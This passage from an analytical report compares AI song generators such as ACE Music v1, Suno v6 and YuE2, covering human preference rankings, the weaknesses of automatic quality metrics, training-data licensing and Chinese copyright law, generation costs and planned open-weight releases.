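Yu and colleagues found that the score also carries most of the style in YuE2. In one test, they gave YuE2 the style description while it wrote the score, but withheld the description when it made the audio. For metal, funk, blues and country, the audio matched the intended style in 115 of 216 songs, compared with 6 when YuE2 never received the description. Songs matched much more often in country (39 of 54) than in funk (9 of 54), perhaps because much of funk is in the bass and drums, which the score leaves out.

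This concerns control rather than quality. It could help explain why listeners prefer planned songs, if setting a suitable key, metre and tempo early makes a song more coherent. However, the experts' preference for planned songs on fit to the request was fairly weak and could be due to chance.

When YuE2 received the style description throughout, all 30 of its blues scores in the final test were in G minor, and 93% of its metal scores were in D♯ minor. The researchers used a single fixed description for each style, and more varied prompts might produce more varied keys. Few listeners would notice the key of a single song, but a model that repeats its choice of key may also repeat itself in ways that are easier to hear. Lanz's complaint about ACE Music v1's creativity would be consistent with a planner that repeats itself, although nobody has shown that ACE's does.

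### How much of this applies to ACE Music v1

YuE2's results make it plausible that Symbolic CoT improves ACE's songs as well as making them editable. If it added 51 points, as planning did for YuE2, ACE Music v1 would score about 1109 without it, behind both Suno v6 and v6-mini. If it added only 15, the low end of the interval, ACE without it would be almost level with Suno v6. So planning could account for all of ACE's lead.

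Any other improvement worth 16 Elo points could also put ACE ahead of Suno. M-A-P's experts also compared the single-network YuE2 with a version that split the work between two networks. They preferred the single network by 53.4% to 35.6%, a gap of about 63 Elo points. Both versions wrote a score first, so a design choice unrelated to planning mattered at least as much. Better training recordings or more natural voices might have a similar effect for ACE.

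Another reason for caution is that YuE2 writes a score and still seems to be around 100 points behind ACE Music v1, so ACE must be planning much better or doing something else better.

ACE could measure the effect of Symbolic CoT on its own model by running M-A-P's test with the feature switched on and off. It doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. M-A-P needed only about 200 judgments to detect the effect in YuE2, and ACE has already collected 500,000 preference pairs, so the test would take it little effort.

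## Automatic quality scores and earlier claims to have matched Suno

Before ACE Music v1 came first in a blind vote, several developers of song generators had reported beating Suno on automatic quality scores. Developers can use these scores to rate thousands of songs without paying listeners, but the scores can be badly wrong about which model people prefer. For example, YuE2 beat Suno v6 on SongBench, one of the best-known scores, but M-A-P's experts preferred Suno v6.

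### How the scores work

SongEval, SongBench and AudioBox each train a neural network to predict people's ratings of recordings from the audio. The network can then rate new songs by itself.

| | AudioBox | SongEval | SongBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | 97,000 clips of speech, sound effects and music, mostly 10–30 seconds long | 2,399 full songs, nearly all from five song generators | 11,717 full songs from Suno, three open generators and professional musicians |
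| Raters | 158 members of the public | 16 people with musical training | 10 people with professional music backgrounds |
| Ratings per recording | 3 | 4 | At least 3 |
| Scale | 1–10 on four criteria | 1–5 on five criteria | 1–10 on seven criteria |

AudioBox comes from Meta. For *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025), Tjandra, Wu and colleagues had raters judge clips on production quality, production complexity, enjoyment and usefulness as material for other content. Only a third of the clips were music, and none were AI-generated. AudioBox takes mono audio sampled at 16 kHz, which excludes stereo and everything above 8 kHz, including much of the shimmer of cymbals. It rates a song in ten-second windows and averages the results. Reordering the windows wouldn't change the score, so AudioBox can't measure whether a song is well structured.

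SongEval is better suited to whole songs. Yao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SongEval*, asked raters to play each song in full and judge its coherence, memorability, vocal phrasing, clarity of structure and musicality. On songs kept out of training, the network's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the raters' own, compared with 0.41 to 0.66 for the four AudioBox scores. But this test favored SongEval, because most of the songs came from generators it had been trained on. (Ruibin Yuan, now ACE's chief scientist, was one of its developers.)

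By 2026 the best generators had improved so much that their SongEval scores were nearly identical. *SongBench* (Wu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports average SongEval scores of 4.45, 4.45 and 4.44 for Suno v4.5, v4.5+ and v5. On the paper's own metric, also called SongBench, they averaged 6.60, 6.79 and 6.86. When both songs in a pair came from Suno, SongEval's ranking matched the experts' only 55% of the time, and SongBench's 62%. Both matched more than 80% of the time when one song came from Suno and the other from LeVo, a weaker open model.

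The way Wu and colleagues chose their raters may have biased SongBench. They rejected candidates who failed to rank the generators in the correct order of quality, and later checked unusual ratings against what they already knew of each model's performance. This removes careless raters, but it could also remove a careful one who preferred an open model to Suno.

### ACE-Step 1.5 and Suno v5

In February 2026, *ACE-Step 1.5* claimed better quality than most commercial models "on commonly used evaluation metrics". Its comparison with Suno v5, then Suno's flagship, was mixed:

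| Measure | ACE-Step 1.5 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|
| SongEval, average of five criteria | 4.67 | 4.65 |
| AudioBox usefulness | 8.09 | 7.87 |
| AudioBox production quality | 8.35 | 8.29 |
| AudioBox production complexity | 6.47 | 6.51 |
| AudioBox enjoyment | 7.42 | 7.69 |
| Match to the requested style | 39.1 | 46.8 |
| Match to the lyrics | 26.3 | 34.2 |

ACE-Step's clearest win was on usefulness, but people vote for the song they like better, which is closer to enjoyment. On enjoyment, ACE-Step scored below all five commercial models in the comparison. Suno also won on style and lyrics, although ACE had built both of those measures itself.

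StepFun, which developed ACE-Step 1.5 with ACE, also organized a blind listening test in which people compared songs made from the same prompts and lyrics. The test placed ACE-Step 1.5 between Suno v4.5 and Suno v5, though the paper gives neither the ratings nor the number of votes. Listeners preferred Suno v5 even in the developers' own test, despite ACE-Step's tiny lead on SongEval.

That lead also disappeared when other teams measured it. The table shows the average SongEval score from three tests:

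| Who ran the test | ACE-Step 1.5 | Suno v5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE and StepFun | 4.67 | 4.65 |
| Wu and colleagues | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| M-A-P | 3.85 | 4.36 |

The prompts probably explain some of the difference. ACE used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write its prompts and lyrics, while M-A-P used requests from real users. The versions and settings of the models may have differed too. ACE-Step's score fell by 0.8 between the first test and the last, more than 30 times its original lead.

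In September 2026 ACE said that its new model was second only to Suno v5.5 on common metrics. It doesn't appear to have named the metrics, and the choice matters. In M-A-P's comparison, Suno v5.5 didn't come first on any of nine automatic measures, and its SongEval average was the lowest of the five Suno models. A model could therefore beat v5.5 on SongEval and still be behind the older v4.5. Suno also replaced v5.5 with v6 in September, so even a well-supported claim to second place would soon have been out of date.

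### YuE2 and Suno v6

M-A-P calculated the scores below from 192 songs per model. The models are in order of their SongBench scores.

| Model | SongBench | SongEval | AudioBox production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuE2 (best-of-8) | 6.96 | 4.30 | 8.27 |
| Mureka 9 | 6.94 | 4.41 | 8.02 |
| Suno v5 | 6.87 | 4.36 | 8.17 |
| YuE2 | 6.73 | 4.26 | 8.26 |
| Suno v5.5 | 6.72 | 4.22 | 8.20 |
| Suno v4.5 | 6.70 | 4.37 | 8.25 |
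| Suno v6 | 6.56 | 4.31 | 8.13 |
| Suno v6-wild | 6.42 | 4.22 | 8.18 |
| HeartMuLa | 6.25 | 4.55 | 8.29 |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 6.01 | 3.85 | 8.05 |

Suno v6 scored lower on SongBench than v5.5, v5 and even v4.5. But of the six commercial models that M-A-P's experts compared with YuE2, v6 did best and v4.5 did worst. Across those six models, the rank correlation between the experts' votes and the scores was 0.14 for SongBench, −0.26 for SongEval and −0.54 for production quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Six models are too few to show that higher scores go with fewer expert votes, but the scores would clearly have been no help in choosing among these six.

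YuE2's 6.96 is also questionable because M-A-P used SongBench's own musicality score to pick the best of eight songs, which almost guaranteed a high SongBench result. This selection raised that score by 0.36 points but SongEval's musicality rating by only 0.04.

Developers can also train a model to score well on a particular metric. HeartMuLa, an open song generator, was trained using SongEval and AudioBox. In M-A-P's test, it scored higher than every Suno model on SongEval but lower than all of them on SongBench.

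*TuneJury* tried something similar with its own automatic judge. A small music generator made 900 tracks, and the researchers trained it further on the 90 with the highest scores. Its average score rose, but its music became less like a reference set of real recordings. When they repeated the process, the score started to fall, and by the third round it was lower than at the start.

### How closely scores agree with listeners

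The largest of these comparisons with ordinary listeners came from ETH Zurich. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 tracks by giving 500 prompts to each of 12 models. For 100 of the prompts, they compared all 12 models and a real recording with one another, which made 78 pairs per prompt and 7,800 in all. Listeners chose which clip in each pair they preferred and which better fitted the description, giving 15,600 comparisons.

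More than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 took part. All spoke fluent English and used music streaming services. Each answered three questions of each kind, plus an attention check that paired a good recording with white noise. All the clips were instrumental and ten seconds long, so the study did not test singing or song structure.

The study tested an older kind of metric, the Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares a whole collection of generated music with a collection of real music. A neural network first turns each recording into a list of numbers describing its sound. The distance is then:

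FAD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

Here μ_r and μ_g are the averages for the real and generated music, and Σ_r and Σ_g describe how the numbers vary around those averages. A smaller distance is better because it means the generated music is more like the reference collection as a whole. FAD doesn't measure whether people enjoy a particular song.

The results depended heavily on the network that described the sound. Based on the study's published figures, the rank correlation with listeners' preferences was about 0.85 for a version of CLAP trained on music, 0.79 for another version of CLAP, and 0.48 to 0.58 for the other three networks.

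Listeners preferred Suno v3.5 overall, but the best metric, despite its correlation of 0.85, ranked it third, behind Suno v3 and Udio. The listeners' ratings put Suno v3.5 about 105 Elo points ahead of Udio, more than six times ACE's lead over Suno v6. The overall correlation was high largely because the 12 models were so unequal, with about 440 points between the best and the worst, and a metric can separate good models from poor ones while still putting the top two in the wrong order.

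The ETH study didn't include SongEval or AudioBox. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) later tested AudioBox on the same preference votes. Its four scores correlated with those votes at 0.48 for usefulness, 0.42 for production quality, 0.41 for enjoyment and almost zero for complexity. On votes from the academic Music Arena, none of the four correlated above 0.33.

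Li and colleagues did much better with a method based on MusicGen, an open music model. They record how well MusicGen predicts each step of a track, how certain its predictions are and which of its internal features are active. A small network then turns these signals into a rating. With the internal features alone, it reached correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 on the ETH votes. Unlike AudioBox, however, it had trained on some of those votes. Its good results on the Music Arena votes may also come partly from recognizing which generator made a track. Each track there appeared in only one vote, so Li and colleagues based its target rating largely on how well its generator had done overall. Recognizing old generators wouldn't help to rate a new one such as ACE Music v1.

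*TuneJury* reports how often automatic judges pick the song that a Music Arena user preferred. SongEval did so in 73.9% of 1,340 pairs, TuneJury in 71.9% and AudioBox in 67.4%. People disagree about music too. When two of the researchers tried the same task on 30 pairs, one matched the users' choices 19 times and the other 21. On a single pair, SongEval may be about as good as another person at guessing what someone will like.

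TuneJury's choice was right about 97% of the time when its scores for two tracks were very far apart, but only about 46% of the time, no better than chance, when the scores were almost the same. A small lead in an automatic score is therefore very weak evidence, at least for a single pair of tracks.

SongEval also has a bias towards pop. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real recordings, with equal numbers from each genre. Pop averaged about 3.5 out of 5 and jazz less than 2.5. In pairs of pop and rock songs, people chose the pop song 64.5% of the time, while SongEval scored it higher 77.4% of the time. The likely cause is the training data, in which pop was the most common genre and had the highest ratings. If Lanz is right that ACE Music v1 works best with pop templates, SongEval would probably overrate it.

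Zhang and colleagues also found correlations above 0.95 among SongEval's five criteria. ACE-Step 1.5 beat Suno v5 on four of them and tied on the other, but because the criteria overlap so much, this result is closer to a single narrow win than to four separate ones.

### What a blind vote adds

A blind vote measures preference directly instead of relying on a network's prediction of it. This matters most when two models are close. The ranking implies that ACE should win 52.3% of votes against Suno v6. If a slight bias towards Suno's sound switched an automatic judge's choice from ACE to Suno in 3% of pairs, and the judge otherwise agreed with listeners, ACE would get 49.3% and drop to second. Rating more songs wouldn't correct this, because the same bias would affect them too.

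Checking the scores on new models also requires human votes. An automatic judge may rate everything from an unfamiliar generator too high or too low because it wasn't trained on that generator's voices or mixing style. *TuneJury* corrects for this by collecting some human votes on the new generator and adjusting the generator's scores to fit them. Until someone does this for ACE Music v1, a high score for it would be hard to interpret.

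Automatic scores still have some advantages over the Artificial Analysis ranking. SongEval and SongBench score the whole song, while an evaluator can vote after ten seconds. SongBench also rates the vocals and the mixing separately, which could help a developer find a weakness. ACE doesn't appear to have published results from either benchmark for ACE Music v1. Such results might indicate whether its songs stay coherent to the end, but they couldn't show whether people prefer it to Suno v6.

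## What the companies say about training data, cost and the planned open version

Most public information about which recordings the models were trained on and what a song costs to generate comes from ACE and Suno themselves. Blind votes and automatic scores are based only on finished songs, so they can't show either.

### Suno's agreement with Warner

Warner Music sued Suno for copyright infringement and settled in November 2025. Constantin (2026) explains in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the settlement committed Suno to launching more advanced licensed models and retiring its existing ones, which Warner had said were trained on its music without permission. Suno is therefore retiring the older models to comply with the settlement as well as because v6 is better.

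Warner's involvement makes this part of Suno's account fairly credible, because Warner has just been in court with Suno and has good reason to check that it keeps its word. But Shulman writes that Suno developed v6 with its partners, without saying that it trained the model only on licensed music. Constantin's headline claims more than the announcement does, though Constantin notes in the article that Suno hasn't said which catalogues it used, how much music they supplied or how the training worked. Suno could have built v6 on an older model, or added recordings from elsewhere, without contradicting its announcement. Shulman also doesn't name Universal or Sony, the two largest record companies, among the partners.

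Constantin says labels are paid starting with the launch of v6, while artists have to wait for a product that doesn't exist yet. Shulman describes that product as a set of experiences built around individual artists, who are paid if they choose to take part.

Licensing doesn't seem to have made Suno's songs worse. In the expert listening test against YuE2, v6 scored about 50 Elo points higher than v5.5, the model it replaced. It might have scored higher still with fewer restrictions, though the labels' help may also have improved it.

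### ACE's records of musicians at work

ACE emphasizes training data that shows how musicians work. When they use ACE Studio, the company can record what the model generated, which parts they kept, deleted or changed, and what they finally chose. A finished MP3 contains only the final choice. 硅星人 and 量子位 both report about 3 million such records, collected with users' permission, but both got the number from ACE, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked it.

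Three million records is a plausible number. With 100,000 paying users, that is 30 records each, which a busy producer could create in a week. But it is unclear what counts as a record, and three million complete work sessions would be far more valuable than three million single changes.

Most or all of ACE's 500,000 preference pairs come from a feature that offers users two finished songs as inspiration. 硅星人 writes that ACE filters these choices before training on them, based on how long the user listened, how many editing steps followed, whether the user published the song and how many likes it got. This should remove many careless clicks, but likes reflect the audience's taste as well as the musician's.

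Guo has built the business around this feedback. He told 祝 that serious users will pay high prices for a good product and also supply better data, and that losing money to acquire users is acceptable if they help improve the model. This makes it more believable that ACE collects the data. It also gives ACE a reason to present the data as its main advantage, because competitors can't easily copy it.

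Neither report explains how ACE asks for permission. A separate question that users can refuse would be stronger evidence of consent than a clause in the terms of service. The user's permission may not be enough, because a film composer can agree to share their edits, but the studio that commissioned the music may own it.

### The recordings behind ACE Music v1

ACE Music v1 must have learned from a very large collection of recordings as well as from edits and preferences, because a model has to be able to produce a song before anyone can correct it. YuE2 was trained on 346,000 hours of music, the equivalent of nearly 7 million three-minute songs. ACE may have needed more or less, but probably not a completely different amount.

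It is unclear which recordings ACE used to train its model and whether it had licences for them. 硅星人 notes that streaming services, video sites and public datasets hold huge amounts of finished music from which a model could learn styles, structures and ways of singing, but it doesn't say that ACE trained on any of it. ACE Studio has more than 160 royalty-free voices, but the term means that users owe nothing for using a voice, and doesn't indicate what the company trained its song generator on.

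Neither Suno nor ACE has said which recordings it trained on. Suno has named some of the companies that worked with it, and ACE has described the user feedback that followed its training on recordings.

### What Chinese law allows

China's interim rules on generative AI require training data to come from lawful sources and forbid developers to infringe intellectual property. These principles are hard to apply to music. 法治日报's *如何厘清AI音乐的法律边界* (2026) points out that there are still no workable rules for licensing songs, disclosing data sources or sharing the income. The organizations that collect royalties for songwriters weren't designed to license millions of songs at once.

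Chinese courts have given developers some room. 时 (2026), in *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？*, describes three cases:

| Court | What it decided |
|---|---|
| A court in Hangzhou | Training can be fair use if it doesn't aim to reproduce the original expression and doesn't harm the work's normal use |
| Shanghai Intellectual Property Court | A model infringes the right of reproduction only if its output reproduces the original work |
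| Guangzhou Internet Court | It refused to order the removal of Ultraman images from a training set, because the owner had no direct evidence that they were in it |

The Hangzhou court still held the platform responsible for failing to act against infringing models and images its users made. The Guangzhou court also found that the images the service produced infringed the owner's rights. In both cases, infringement was easier to establish in the output than in the training.

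The Hangzhou and Guangzhou cases were about images, and courts might not treat music the same way. A song generator's output can compete with the songs it was trained on, for example as background music in a restaurant. If a court decided that this harmed the songs' normal use, the Hangzhou reasoning wouldn't protect the developer. 时 concludes that China hasn't settled whether training on copyrighted work requires permission, although there is broad agreement that nobody may train on pirated copies.

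Singing raises a further problem because a recording also contains the singer's voice. In an opinion on AI disputes issued on 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court said that developers may generally train on personal information that is already public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. But a voiceprint, which can identify someone, counts as sensitive information under Chinese privacy law and requires separate consent.

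游 (2026) describes two ways to read this in *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子*. On the strict reading, a developer needs separate consent from everyone whose voice it uses. On the other, a voice would be sensitive only when someone uses it to identify a person or in a way that harms their dignity. 游, an intellectual property lawyer, thinks the court favours the second reading but can't say so openly because the statute is too strict. A song generator trained on millions of vocal recordings would be in serious difficulty under the strict reading.

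Some musicians are already objecting. 法治日报 reports that a singer recently released a song with a notice forbidding its use for AI training, the first such notice in Chinese-language pop. As the Guangzhou case shows, it may be very hard to prove that someone ignored the notice.

### Whether the ranking compares like with like

Artificial Analysis doesn't adjust its ratings for training data, so a model trained on unlicensed music could gain an advantage over one that wasn't. If Suno's agreements lowered v6's rating by 16 points, that would account for ACE's entire lead.

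There isn't enough evidence to say that this happened. ACE could have licensed its recordings privately, and Suno could have trained v6 on more than its partners' catalogues. Being a Chinese company doesn't exempt ACE from foreign law. Guo told 祝 that the company has servers in the United States and Europe as well as mainland China, and most of its paying users are in Europe and North America. A rights holder in one of those regions might be able to sue ACE in their own country.

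Licensing could also be an advantage because a record label may be able to supply clean master recordings, separate vocal and instrumental tracks, and accurate lyrics and credits. These are better training material than compressed copies of finished songs. It isn't publicly known whether Suno received any of this from its partners.

The difference matters most to users who want to publish their songs. Constantin reports that songs made on Suno can become eligible for distribution through Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore, which send music to the major streaming services. ACE's Creator plan includes the right to commercial use, but users can't tell from this whether a label might later object to the model itself.

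### A fifth of Suno's cost

硅星人 reports that ACEx, the company's in-house model, generates a four-minute song in about 30 seconds on one A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020. It puts the cost at about a fifth of Suno v5.5's.

The speed is believable, since 量子位 usually got two songs from ACE Music in less than a minute, though it's unclear what hardware generated them or whether ACE Music v1 is the same model as ACEx. The cost comparison with Suno is much harder to check, because ACE doesn't appear to have explained how it estimated Suno's costs, and Suno's prices would be a poor guide to what it spends.

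If an A100 rents for $1.50 an hour, 30 seconds cost 1.25 cents, and a song from Suno v5.5 would cost 6.25 cents if the claim is right. Suno's users make more than 7 million songs a day, which at that rate would cost roughly $440,000 a day, or $160 million a year. That is more than half of the $300 million in annual recurring revenue that Suno had passed by February.

A fast-growing company could spend that much, but it seems high. A subscriber paying $8 a month for up to 500 songs would also become unprofitable after 128 songs. These figures suggest that the real difference could well be smaller than fivefold, but they don't disprove the claim, because most subscribers may make far fewer songs and many songs are shorter than four minutes.

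ACE's other figures are at least consistent with its cost per song. 硅星人 puts ACE Studio's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, at about 90%, and credits this to the company having its own model. With revenue of $2 million a month, that leaves about $200,000 for direct costs. At 1.25 cents a song, $200,000 would pay for 16 million songs, or 160 for each of 100,000 paying users. If users make far fewer songs than that, there would be plenty left for servers and payment fees.

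But ACE Studio has no free version outside China, while ACE Music gives each user up to ten free songs a day. Someone who used the whole allowance for a month would cost ACE about $3.75. The margin on ACE Music is therefore probably lower than on ACE Studio.

The claim is also out of date because it compares ACE with Suno v5.5, which Suno has replaced with v6. Suno hasn't said what v6 costs to run. Customers wouldn't notice a difference in running costs anyway, because the two companies charge almost the same. Lower costs would help ACE mainly by letting it give away more songs, or generate several and return the best.

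### ACE's earlier open models

ACE reportedly plans to release a lightweight open-source version of ACE Music v1 in late 2026. Its size, licence and exact contents are unclear, as is whether it had come out by early December. The ACE-Step models are the best guide to what it might be like.

ComfyUI Wiki's *ACE-Step* lists both the first version and version 1.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence, but AMD, whose chips can run version 1.5, lists that version's licence as MIT. The discrepancy makes little difference to musicians, because both licences allow people to change the model and use it commercially. Apache 2.0 also includes an explicit patent licence, which might matter to a company building a product. In April 2026 ACE-Step added a larger model, 1.5 XL, in three variants.

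| Model | Released | Size | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Step V1 | May 2025 | 3.5 billion parameters | – |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | February 2026 | Choice of planners with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, plus a decoder | Less than 4 GB |
| ACE-Step 1.5 XL | 2 April 2026 | 4-billion-parameter decoder, with the same choice of planners | At least 12 GB; 20 GB or more recommended |

Each parameter normally takes two bytes, so the XL decoder, which produces the sound, needs about 8 GB and the largest planner another 8 GB. Both fit in 20 GB of graphics memory, with some room left for the calculations. A 12 GB card can run both only by offloading, which means moving parts of the model into the computer's ordinary memory when they aren't needed, and this takes time.

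ACE Studio and StepFun's *Ace Step1.5* (2026) rates the planners on three abilities, and the smaller ones are less capable. The largest is "strong" on all three, the middle one "medium" on all three, and the smallest "medium" on two and "weak" on the third. A lightweight ACE Music v1 would probably be less capable too, and if ACE shrank the part that writes the score, users might notice the difference in the melody and chords.

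ACE-Step 1.5 is also very fast. *ACE-Step 1.5* reports that generating a full song takes less than two seconds on an A100, compared with the 30 seconds reported for ACEx, and less than ten seconds on an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020. AMD measured slower speeds on its own hardware. Its Radeon AI PRO R9700 card generates music at about four times playback speed, so a three-minute song takes about 45 seconds. The Ryzen AI Max+ processor needs about 100 seconds. AMD may have used slower settings, and it wants to sell these chips, but its test is useful outside evidence that the model works on a personal computer.

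This record makes the new promise fairly credible. ACE has taken part in three open releases in less than a year, and 量子位 reports that ACE-Step, ACE-Step 1.5 and YuE, which members of ACE's team helped to build, had more than 33,000 stars on GitHub by November. (A star is closer to a bookmark than a download, so this measures interest more than use.)

But ACE developed ACE-Step with StepFun, and those models aren't evidence that ACE is willing to open the in-house model its products depend on. It has a reason to hold something back, because fewer people would pay $9.90 a month for ACE Music v1 if they could run an equally good model at home.

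### What "open" could mean

A company can call a model open while releasing only some of the parts:

| Part | What its release would allow |
|---|---|
| The weights and the code to run them | Making songs on a private computer, without a subscription |
| The score-writing part | Editing the melody and chords before generating the audio |
| The training code | Adapting the model or repeating the training |
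| The training recordings, or a list of them | Checking whose music the model learned from |
| A licence for commercial use | Selling the songs or building a product on the model |

The score-writing part of ACE Music v1 is the most important part to release. Outside researchers could use it to change a single note and check whether the singer and the rest of the performance stay the same. They could also generate songs with and without the score to see whether it improves them. A release without this part would be another generator that turns a prompt into audio, which ACE-Step already does.

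YuE2 is a fuller release. M-A-P offers the generator, the program that turns the generator's output into sound, the transcription model SheetSage2 and the test prompts. The generator includes the score-writing part, so users can already experiment with editable scores at home. The release doesn't include the recordings that M-A-P trained YuE2 on.

YuE2's CC BY-NC 4.0 licence lets people use, share and change the model for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Researchers and hobbyists can work within those terms, but a company would need separate permission to put YuE2 into a paid app, and a musician who wanted to sell songs made with it would be taking a risk. If ACE released its lightweight version under the same terms as ACE-Step, it would be more useful to professionals than YuE2, even if its songs were no better.

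A permissive licence gives users the developer's permission to use the weights, but the developer can't give away rights that belong to other people. If a court decided that ACE had trained on songs unlawfully, an MIT or Apache licence wouldn't protect a company that built a product on the model.

One clear advantage of downloaded weights over a website is that the owner can't easily take them back. Suno is withdrawing its older models, so people who preferred v4.5 will lose it. ACE advertised acemusic.ai as "100% free" in its notes for ACE-Step 1.5, but by November it required a subscription to download a song. A user who keeps a copy of an open model can go on using it whatever happens to the service. They can also train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes the model imitate their style, on a few of their own songs.

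### How much a lightweight version could improve on

MiniMax Music 3.0, the anchor of the vocal ranking at 1000 points, is reportedly an open-weight model. At that score, it should lose about 71.5% of its votes against ACE Music v1. This roughly indicates how far open models have trailed the leader and how much room a lightweight version has to narrow the gap.

If the lightweight version lost half of ACE's 160-point lead over MiniMax, it would score 1080. It would win about 61% of votes against MiniMax and 39% against the full ACE Music v1. It would have come fourth in the ranking of 3 November, between Mureka V9.5 and Mureka V9.

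YuE2, with an estimated score of 1045 to 1075, is probably harder to beat than MiniMax. If the lightweight ACE model scored 1080, it might be only slightly better than YuE2, and its advantage would come mainly from the licence, if ACE allowed commercial use. If it scored 1040, it would probably rank below YuE2, and people who didn't need to sell their songs would have little reason to switch.

Suno's v6-mini is only 12 points behind v6, so a lighter model doesn't have to be much worse. But v6-mini runs in a data centre and could still be too large for a home computer. To run on the same machines as the smallest version of ACE-Step 1.5, ACE's model would have to fit into less than 4 GB of graphics memory, which holds fewer than 2 billion parameters at a time at two bytes per parameter.
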